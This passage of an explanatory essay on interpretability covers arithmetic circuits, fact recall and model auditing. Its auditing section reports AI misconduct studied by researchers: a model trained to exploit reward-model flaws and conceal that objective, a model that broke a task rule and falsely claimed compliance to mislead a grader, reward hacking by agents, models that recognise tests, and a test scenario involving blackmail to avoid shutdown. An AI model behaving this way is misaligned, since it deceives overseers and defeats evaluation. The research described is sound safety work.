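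The team trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 pattern, yet a simple classifier could not identify the last digit from it better than chance. For the transformer, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Kantamneni and Tegmark's case therefore depends on their replacement experiments, not on the periodic patterns that led to them.

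### Do the three accounts conflict?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link between the accounts. The team asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and could have added modulo 12. When the team copied the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

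Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each active neuron adds a vector on its group's circle, and the combined vector points to the position of the sum.

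One neuron in the period-5 group multiplies two values read from the input. In questions about time, one value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore responds to "six hours after 15:00", for example. Under the first account, it is a heuristic about remainders. It is also like one entry in a table of 25 pairs of remainders, and the vector it adds helps to represent the sum on a circle.

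The accounts can therefore describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Similarly, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that a model can contain both heuristics and an exact method for comparing quantities.

The multiplication might be part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, but the evidence is incomplete. Only about 17 of the 28 neurons read the two inputs separately on questions about months, days and hours, and none did so in ordinary addition. The team also thinks it missed some neurons with long periods, because the remaining errors were mostly in sums of two large numbers.

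Disagreement remains over whether the model memorised each table entry separately or whether the entries are parts of a shared wave. A possible test is to remove the unit for 6 + 9 from the original model and run all 10,000 sums. In 200 of them, one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Another 800 also have answers ending in 5. If the entry is independent, the damage should be mostly limited to the 200. If it is part of a wave, accuracy should also fall on sums with other last digits, in a regular pattern.

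In a small experiment of this kind, Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums. This shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The result fits the wave account, but a table for odd and even has only four entries, too few to distinguish the two explanations.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models, and found that the same neurons are used across formats. For problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but not another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none.

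The result shows that the neurons carry the information the model needs to answer. It is weaker evidence about the method, because many of the neurons are in layers where a classifier can already decode the answer, so the transfer may just copy the answer. These experiments also used models from the Llama 3 family. For the newer models, Fu and colleagues provide evidence about how the models represent numbers, but not about the steps they use to add them.

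### What each account predicts for larger numbers

The accounts differ more clearly in what they imply about sums outside the range that researchers have tested:

| Description | Prediction for larger numbers |
|---|---|
| A table of complete sums | No answer for a sum that is not in the table |
| Separate heuristics | Success only where enough rules apply to the new range |
| A last-digit table and an estimate of size | The last digit is right, but the digits before it may be wrong |
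| Circles with periods up to 100 | The last two digits are right, but the answer may be off by a multiple of 100 |
| The school method | The right answer at any length, if the model can repeat the steps |

For 1,436 + 2,859, which is 4,295, the last-digit table still gives 5. But the estimate of size must be accurate to within about five, or 0.1% of the answer, to choose between 4,285, 4,295 and 4,305. For 36 + 59, the same margin is about 5% of the answer. A method that works well for two-digit numbers could therefore fail on four-digit ones even if the model knows every entry in the last-digit table.

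The experiment with months hints at the error that the circles predict. Copying a sum of 14 into an addition problem also raised the probability of 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in questions about months because those sums are always small. This effect came from an artificial intervention, though, not from a mistake the model made by itself.

Most of these experiments could not test the predictions properly because they used only numbers that fit into one token, and longer numbers may require a different method. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch to add multi-token numbers, which made each token of the answer a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned circular representations. With single-token numbers, models learned these representations only under some training methods. Nikankin and colleagues note that their conclusions may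 not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer can learn an explicit carry when trained on multiplication in a suitable text format. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics found in large language models, whose training data did not require a systematic carry.

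## Recalling athletes' sports: when only a table seems to be left

A network can calculate most of a sum even if it looks up the last digit in a table, but almost no rule connects athletes' names to their sports. A language model that knows many athletes therefore has to store most of their sports one by one, so it isn't obvious what an explanation could add to a list of athletes and their sports.

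In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain this kind of recall neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. They found the part of the model that does the recalling but could not explain how it works, and then asked whether there was any further explanation to find.

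### From the whole model to five layers

Each prompt contained a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished sentence about another athlete. The athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, and the team kept only those whose sport the model predicted with more than 50% probability.

To find where the model settles on the sport, Google DeepMind replaced components' outputs with those from prompts about athletes in other sports. A few attention heads had most of the direct effect on the answer. They mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name, so the model already represents the sport there. The team turned the weights of the most important head, in layer 16, into a simple classifier that scores the three sports. They then removed more and more of the model and checked how often the classifier still chose the right one:

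| What the team kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% |
| The model up to layer 16, then the classifier | 98% |
| Only the name as input, attention only in layers 0 and 1, and MLP layers up to 15 | 94% |
| The same, with MLP layers only up to 6 | 85% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name. For a two-token name, this amounts to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6, which contain about 50,000 neurons, then convert the sum into a representation of the sport. On a filtered set of two-token names, this reduced model was 86% accurate. The team had therefore isolated a lookup with simple inputs, three possible outputs and no attention, but still had to explain how its neurons work.

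### Do single neurons recognise full names?

The lookup has to combine the first and last names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that doesn't mean someone called Michael Duncan does. One neuron can detect the full name "Michael Jordan" by computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, so the result is positive only when both names are present.

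One neuron per athlete would be an inefficient use of neurons, so Google DeepMind considered a version in which each neuron serves several athletes. For example, ReLU(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1) is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It is also active for Tim Jordan, which is a mistake. But if every neuron covers a different set of athletes, such mistakes could cancel out while the contributions to the right sport add up. The team called this hypothesis single-step detokenization, and it failed three tests:

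- If each neuron reads the names and contributes directly to the answer, the five layers should not need one another's outputs. Replacing what one layer passes to another with its average made the model clearly worse, especially for connections from layer 2.
- If a neuron recognises Michael Jordan, it should matter equally for everything the model knows about him. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts. Neurons that mattered for one fact generally did not matter for another. The only moderate correlation was between two years, those of his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance.
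- The neurons that contribute directly to the answer should themselves combine the names. The team measured how much more active a neuron is for a full name than its parts would predict. In the median case, only about 23% of the combined effect came from these neurons, so most of the combining happens earlier.

The team warned against relying too much on the 23%, because calculating it involved many subjective choices. But the other two results are also evidence against the hypothesis, and together they make a strong case.

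*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a more general reason to doubt schemes like this. Linsefors expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference.

### Do early layers scramble the names?

Under the other hypothesis, hash and lookup, early layers turn each full name into a vector that has little in common with the vectors for other names, even names that share a first name or surname. Later layers look up the sport that belongs to that vector.

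The scrambling would solve a problem that also came up with addition. If a neuron only adds up evidence from a first and last name, and it is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Once each full name has its own vector, a single neuron can respond to all baseball players and nobody else.

Two findings suggest that the early layers do more than scramble names. A classifier could predict the sport from the sum of the two name vectors with about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. If the early layers only scrambled names, the sport should not be readable from their activations until the lookup begins. The strongest signs of a separate lookup stage appeared between layers 4 and 5. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, although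 pure scrambling should treat both alike.

A further test gave some support to the hypothesis. If a layer f only adds up the effects of the two names, then:

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Google DeepMind measured how far each MLP layer departs from this equation. On their scale, 0 means that the equation holds exactly and 1 means that the swapped names are no more related to the originals than any other unknown names are. Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, while layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4. So training made these layers better at breaking up the sum, although they may do other things too.

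The team also found a neuron in layer 5 whose role they could partly interpret. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron seems partly to strengthen information about baseball that earlier layers have already extracted. It also responded to some apparently unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

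These results rule out strict hash and lookup but fit a weaker version, in which early layers mostly scramble names and also begin to represent the sport. The team found this version extremely hard to disprove, because almost any result between the two extremes fits it. They judged that they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the lookup. They could say which layers perform the lookup and what its inputs and outputs are, but not how the weights connect a particular name to a particular sport.

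### The argument that only a table remains

Google DeepMind then argued that this failure may come from the task. In a pure memorisation task, known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team.

The argument uses two kinds of feature. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", is too specific to be much use for generalising. A macrofeature describes an input in general terms and could help with new examples if it is relevant to the task. "First name is George" is a macrofeature, but it is almost irrelevant to which sport someone plays.

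A circuit explanation needs meaningful intermediate steps. In pure memorisation, the only relevant macrofeature these steps could represent is the answer itself. We can still describe every neuron as a weighted list of microfeatures, but that list is only a lookup table for the neuron. Google DeepMind concluded that a circuit explanation of pure memorisation is impossible, except in the trivial sense of writing out the whole lookup table.

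### Testing the argument on four athletes

Imagine that there are only four athletes, whose names combine Michael or Tim with Jordan or Duncan, and that someone tossed a coin to choose each one's sport. A network with two neurons can store the results:

A = ReLU(Michael + Jordan)

B = ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

output = A − 2B

An output of 0 means basketball and 1 means baseball.

| Athlete | Sport | A | B | Output |
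|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Basketball | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | Basketball | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | Baseball | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | Baseball | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The claim that there are no relevant macrofeatures holds here. Each sport has one Michael and one Jordan. Because coin tosses decided the sports, nothing in the table would help us guess the sport of a fifth athlete called Michael Smith.

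The claim that every neuron is a weighted list also holds. Neuron A is 2 × "is Michael Jordan" + 1 × "is Michael Duncan" + 1 × "is Tim Jordan", and neuron B is 1 × "is Michael Jordan". Subtracting twice neuron B from neuron A leaves the two baseball players, which is the complete lookup table.

However, this is true of any network on any finite set of inputs, including networks that generalise. Networks that generalise differ in that their lists may have a more useful reading. Suppose that all Michaels play basketball and all Tims play baseball. A neuron that is active for Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan can then be described as a list of two people, but also as representing "first name is Michael", which correctly predicts Michael Smith's sport.

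The last step of the argument is that pure memorisation has no such interpretation, but the example casts doubt on this. Neuron A counts how many of the names "Michael" and "Jordan" an athlete has, and neuron B detects whether the athlete has both. The network computes XOR, so an athlete plays baseball if exactly one of the two names is present. This is a short algorithm with meaningful intermediate steps, even though the sports are random.

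The rule fits only by luck. Such luck is common with only four athletes and two sports, because there are just 16 possible tables. If Tim Jordan switches to basketball, we have to change only one row of the table, but the XOR rule no longer works. The two neurons also fail, because they treat Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan alike. With 1,500 athletes and three equally common sports, a random table takes about 2,400 bits to write down, and almost no such table has a much shorter description.

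For a long list, the argument therefore rules out a short account of why each athlete has a particular sport, but not an account of how the network finds the right entry. A first name, for example, can help identify the athlete even if it is useless for predicting a sport.

The team also trained small networks on pairs of whole numbers with random labels, a task where it knew all the data and could generate as much as it liked. These networks were no easier to interpret. This result supports the argument, though failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that none exists.

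### Rules of thumb and other explanations

Recalling real facts is rarely pure memorisation. Google DeepMind compares many facts to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but speakers must memorise exceptions such as "children". Facts can also be related to one another. For example, if a person's nationality often goes with their first language, a network can store both more efficiently together than separately.

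Some athletes' surnames help to identify their sport, and a name's cultural origin may too. This explains why the classifier was better than chance before the lookup began. We can hope to find macrofeatures for this part of the task, but the model is much more accurate than the team thought such clues could make it, so the rest of its accuracy has to come from memory.

Even for that part, we can ask how the network organises its storage. Each neuron might be a weak classifier that is only slightly better than guessing, and the network might add up their votes. If 101 independent neurons each choose correctly between two sports 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This explanation would describe the lookup without giving any neuron a meaning. But there are endless hypotheses of this kind and no efficient way to search them. The team also doubted that confirming one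 would be much use without meaningful intermediate steps.

We could also try to explain why the model gives an answer rather than how, using influence functions to estimate which training examples affected it. If a team trained a network only to memorise a list, they would already know the source of each answer. But a language model picks up facts while learning to predict text, so tracing a fact to its sources could tell us something new.

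### Building the table by hand

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (November 2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford calculated weights that make an MLP store a chosen list of facts, instead of trying to decode the facts in a trained model.

This MLP has two parts. An encoder turns the vector for a key, such as "France", into a short code for the matching value, "Paris". A decoder then expands the code into a vector close enough to the one for "Paris" that the model can distinguish it from all other values. The decoder can be a random matrix, so the individual numbers in the code need not mean anything.

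The code can be short because the length needed to distinguish F values grows only with the logarithm of F. Storing F facts takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the theoretical minimum. Picking one of 1,000 values takes about 10 bits, and picking one of a million takes about 20. Storing a million facts therefore takes about 2,000 times as many parameters as storing a thousand.

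Language models also store facts at this rate, which earlier constructions did not reach. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), the technical paper behind the project, reports that the construction keeps pace with trained MLPs as the number of facts or the size of the vectors changes. A later paper, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), gives an explicit formula for the weights. Inside a transformer, MLPs built with this formula need 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than previous constructions to store the same number of facts.

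The argument about athletes does not rule out this kind of explanation. We know what the encoder and decoder do and can prove that they return the right values, although we still need the table to know which value belongs to which key. But a trained model may use a different method that is equally efficient, so matching its storage rate is no better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching its answers.

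The project also showed that a table can be useful without meaningful intermediate steps. Dugan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to use a separate MLP as its store of facts, and it recalled more than 99% of them. When they replaced a trained MLP with another that held different facts, the transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on unrelated tokens changed by less than 3%. They had to remove the connections that let information bypass the MLP and freeze parts of the attention layer so that it could not store facts itself. Ordinary language models do not keep their facts in a separate component, so swapping them is harder.

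### Separating memorised material from shared mechanisms

Another approach is to find the weights that behave like a table without reading the table's entries. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss changes when its weights change slightly in a given direction.

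Each memorised passage depends heavily on a few directions in the weights, and these differ between passages. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for a single passage and 0 for 99 others, while a direction used for general grammar has a curvature of 2 for all 100. The average curvatures are 0.5 and 2. Directions used for memorisation therefore look flat when their curvature is averaged over many texts, although they are sharp for the passages that depend on them.

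Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 7B, whose public training data let them look for passages that the model reproduces word for word. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

They then removed the flattest directions from some of the model's MLP weights. The model reproduced far fewer memorised passages, including ones they had not selected for removal. It also got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic. It could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant fact, and its logical reasoning survived and sometimes improved.

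This suggests that recalling a fact relies on narrower parts of the weights than reading the same fact in a prompt does. Merullo and colleagues place facts such as the capital of France between word-for-word memorisation and reasoning, because the model can use them in many different sentences, so the division between tables and algorithms isn't clean. The damage to arithmetic fits the earlier finding that language models use something like a table for single-digit sums, but it doesn't show that the models memorised each sum individually.

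### Do readable neurons refute the argument?

Two papers from 2026 found neurons with clear roles in recalling facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports "entity cells", which are neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Suppressing one of these neurons makes the model forget facts about one person or thing, and activating it is often enough to make the model recall them. Many of the neurons also respond when the name is misspelled, given as an acronym or written in another language.

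An entity cell represents a microfeature, like a readable label on one row of the table, so it is compatible with the argument about pure memorisation. It makes the lookup less mysterious than it seemed in Pythia, where the neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan mostly did not matter for others. But the two models may work differently, and the paper reports entity cells for only a subset of the entities it tested.

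Shone and Dunlap conclude that distributed facts are still readable, because the many neurons a model uses to recall a fact mostly represent related concepts. This is good evidence against the view that distributed storage is always illegible, but it doesn't refute the argument about pure memorisation. Many of the facts that people ask language models about have useful connections to other facts. Who wrote the fourth Gospel, for instance, is connected to the Bible, the apostles and common Christian names, which all help to narrow down the answer. These are relevant macrofeatures, so a network representing them is consistent with the argument.

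Shone and Dunlap also interpret neurons by their outputs. A neuron that contributes "basketball" may be interpretable because earlier layers have already looked up the answer. Google DeepMind excluded such features from its argument because they appear only after the lookup, and its own baseball neuron was partly of this kind. Labelling the basketball neuron does not explain how the model got from "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball.

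Researchers could test the argument directly by training a language model on invented names with randomly assigned sports, so that no related concept could help. If they then found meaningful steps between the names and the sports, other than labels for individual people and early signs of the answer, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

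## Auditing a model for hidden behaviour: which descriptions helped

An auditor wants to find out whether a language model does anything its developers would want to stop. That doesn't require knowing how the model stores every athlete's sport. The auditor has to form a suspicion and confirm it, or else show that nothing is wrong. A description of the model may help with one of these jobs and be useless for the others.

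### A model with a concealed objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

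*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. According to these documents, the study found 52 preferences that all reward models share. They range from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason. An auditor therefore has to find the single cause of dozens of odd habits.

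*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Simply asking the model was unlikely to work, because its makers had trained it not to reveal its objective. Between them, the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed. With only four teams, differences in skill could partly explain these results.

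Later experiments, which replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, also suggest that the data mattered. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only if the SAE's own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Such a tool would be less useful in a real audit, where the documents behind a bad behaviour might be extremely rare or might not exist.

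### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) partly to avoid this problem. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation vector and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is ordinary text, so nobody has to label features.

It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, then:

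loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average squared distance of h from its mean

For example, if the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the text accounts for 70% of the variance. Anthropic's NLAs reached 60–80%.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise many snippets of text. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then improved the reconstructions with reinforcement learning,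 which rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor continued to train on those texts.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The two models could also develop a private code that looks like normal English. To test for this, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

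An NLA gives a feature-level description in prose. It describes what the model represents at one point in one text, but not how the model combines those features or what algorithm it follows.

### Suspicions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They were most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought to test.

An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian even at tokens before the word "vodka", and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The team then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

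The model seemed to infer the user's native language from very weak clues, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer mistakenly left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. A behavioural test could have revealed the language switching, but it would have given less direct evidence of the cause.

In another case, which looked more like dishonesty, Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later drew on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive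 anyone. The claim that it had no such plan is weaker than the finding about the early answer, because it relies on the absence of earlier references to deception in the explanations.

During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA helped interpret a case of cheating. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model never mentioned this in its written output.

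### From a suspicion to a confirmed cause

An explanation from an NLA is not enough to confirm a suspicion. For the language switching, the malformed training examples confirmed it. For the arithmetic problem, the researchers drew an attribution graph like the one for 36 + 59. It showed that a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the model used the tool, and that this feature influenced the final answer more than the tool's "ends in 92". The graph and the NLA could both be wrong, but only if two different methods had led to the same error.

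Researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. They pass the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and subtract one result from the other:

steering vector = reconstruction of edited text − reconstruction of original text

They then add a scaled version of this vector to the model's activation. In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and it normally ended with "rabbit". The explanations already mentioned rabbits at the end of the first line. The team edited them, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". About half of the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd sentences.

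This shows that the text has some connection to the output, but a vector made from the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers far more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit did not name any particular number, so the result is harder to explain as a boost to certain words. But small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

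### How an explanation can be wrong

NLA explanations contain made-up details. One explanation of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in these errors. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and even the false ones were usually related to the text. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual statements. The error rate stayed roughly the same throughout training.

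All these tests used statements about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor is more interested in statements about reasoning that the model did not write down, and nobody knows whether the same patterns apply to those. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE or a simple classifier is much less able to do this.

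The reconstructor gives only limited protection against false descriptions. Suppose an activation represents only "recipe with chocolate", but the verbaliser adds "a known bias of reward models" because it has learned to associate the two. The reconstructor began as a copy of the same model, so it may have learned the same association. It could then use the added words to reconstruct the activation more accurately, and training would reward the verbaliser for adding them.

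### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model with the concealed objective. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original experiment. It could question the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The team trained the NLA and the SAE on general text, without the invented documents. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its habits were documented flaws of reward models.

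In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with no access to the training data won the auditing game 12–15% of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected this habit to the model's others.

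This improves on tools that depend on finding the documents, but some of the choices behind it would be harder to make in a real audit. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read, and NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through, as in the tests on other models, mentioned individual habits but not their common cause.

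The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The test is still realistic, because auditors can copy a real model in the same way. But a win shows only that the NLA revealed something true about the model, which the activation itself may not have contained.

Searching the data was still better when the agent looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. The NLA did not help these agents further. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA raised their success rate. The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did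 not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

A success rate of around 13% may be enough to raise suspicions, because an auditor can run the agent many times. If the runs were independent, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one in ten would succeed. The auditor would then again need some way to confirm which reports were correct.

### Detecting a problem that someone has already named

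When auditors know what they are looking for, they can use a simpler tool. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. One of the simplest methods subtracts one average from another:

direction = average activation on harmful examples − average activation on harmless examples

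A new activation counts as harmful if it points far enough in this direction. The probe doesn't explain how the model works, and it needs examples of the problem before it can detect more of them.

SAE features should have an advantage here if they separate the relevant property from everything else. In 2024, Anthropic researchers compared classifiers built on SAE features with classifiers built on raw activations, using prompts about biological weapons. The feature-based classifiers could be competitive, but they added a lot of complexity. The researchers considered raw activations a strong baseline and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most.

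Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including on kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. By December the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

Descriptions of neurons are useful for detection when nobody has labelled examples yet. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a similarity search choose neurons based on the passages that activate them, automated descriptions of them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods.

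Shone and Dunlap also compared every neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Finetuning means training an existing model further, and it can introduce a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in this way. It narrows the search from everything the model does to what finetuning changed, but it requires a copy of the original model and would miss any problem the original already had.

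Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) compares probes with a method that doesn't use activations. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for AI agents.

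The researchers found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. Ordinary web text that strongly activated this direction included a passage about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This suggests that the direction represents something more general than a pattern in the coding examples. Probes caught cases that another language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning, and they also worked well outside their training data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent comparison would be valuable, but the result gives a reason to look inside a model even when its written reasoning is available.

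### Tests that the model may recognise

A behavioural test can show that a model did something harmful, but finding no harmful behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that detects the test may behave differently in real use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs of this in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the explanation of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic reports that 16% of responses counted as aware in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

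The counting rule makes the exact percentages hard to interpret. If the method wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of responses. It flagged two of 50 sampled internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise level and reported that 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. The margin between 4% and 5% is small, given that two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The results of 16% and 26% are more convincing.

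Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the team changed the conditions and checked whether the measurements changed too. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several differences were within the noise. However, the NLA might be detecting that a prompt looks like a benchmark rather than that the model treats it as one, and rewriting the prompt would affect both. In another experiment, the team kept the prompt the same and steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested. The rates moved as expected on all six evaluations. This is better evidence, but the activations that the NLA read included the steering vector.

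The NLA can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model states it. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model wrote about this suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even when they applied the NLA to tokens right beside the written suspicion, the explanations did not mention the suspicion. They therefore recommend using the measurements to compare evaluations, not as the probability that a model suspects a test.

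### Showing that nothing is wrong

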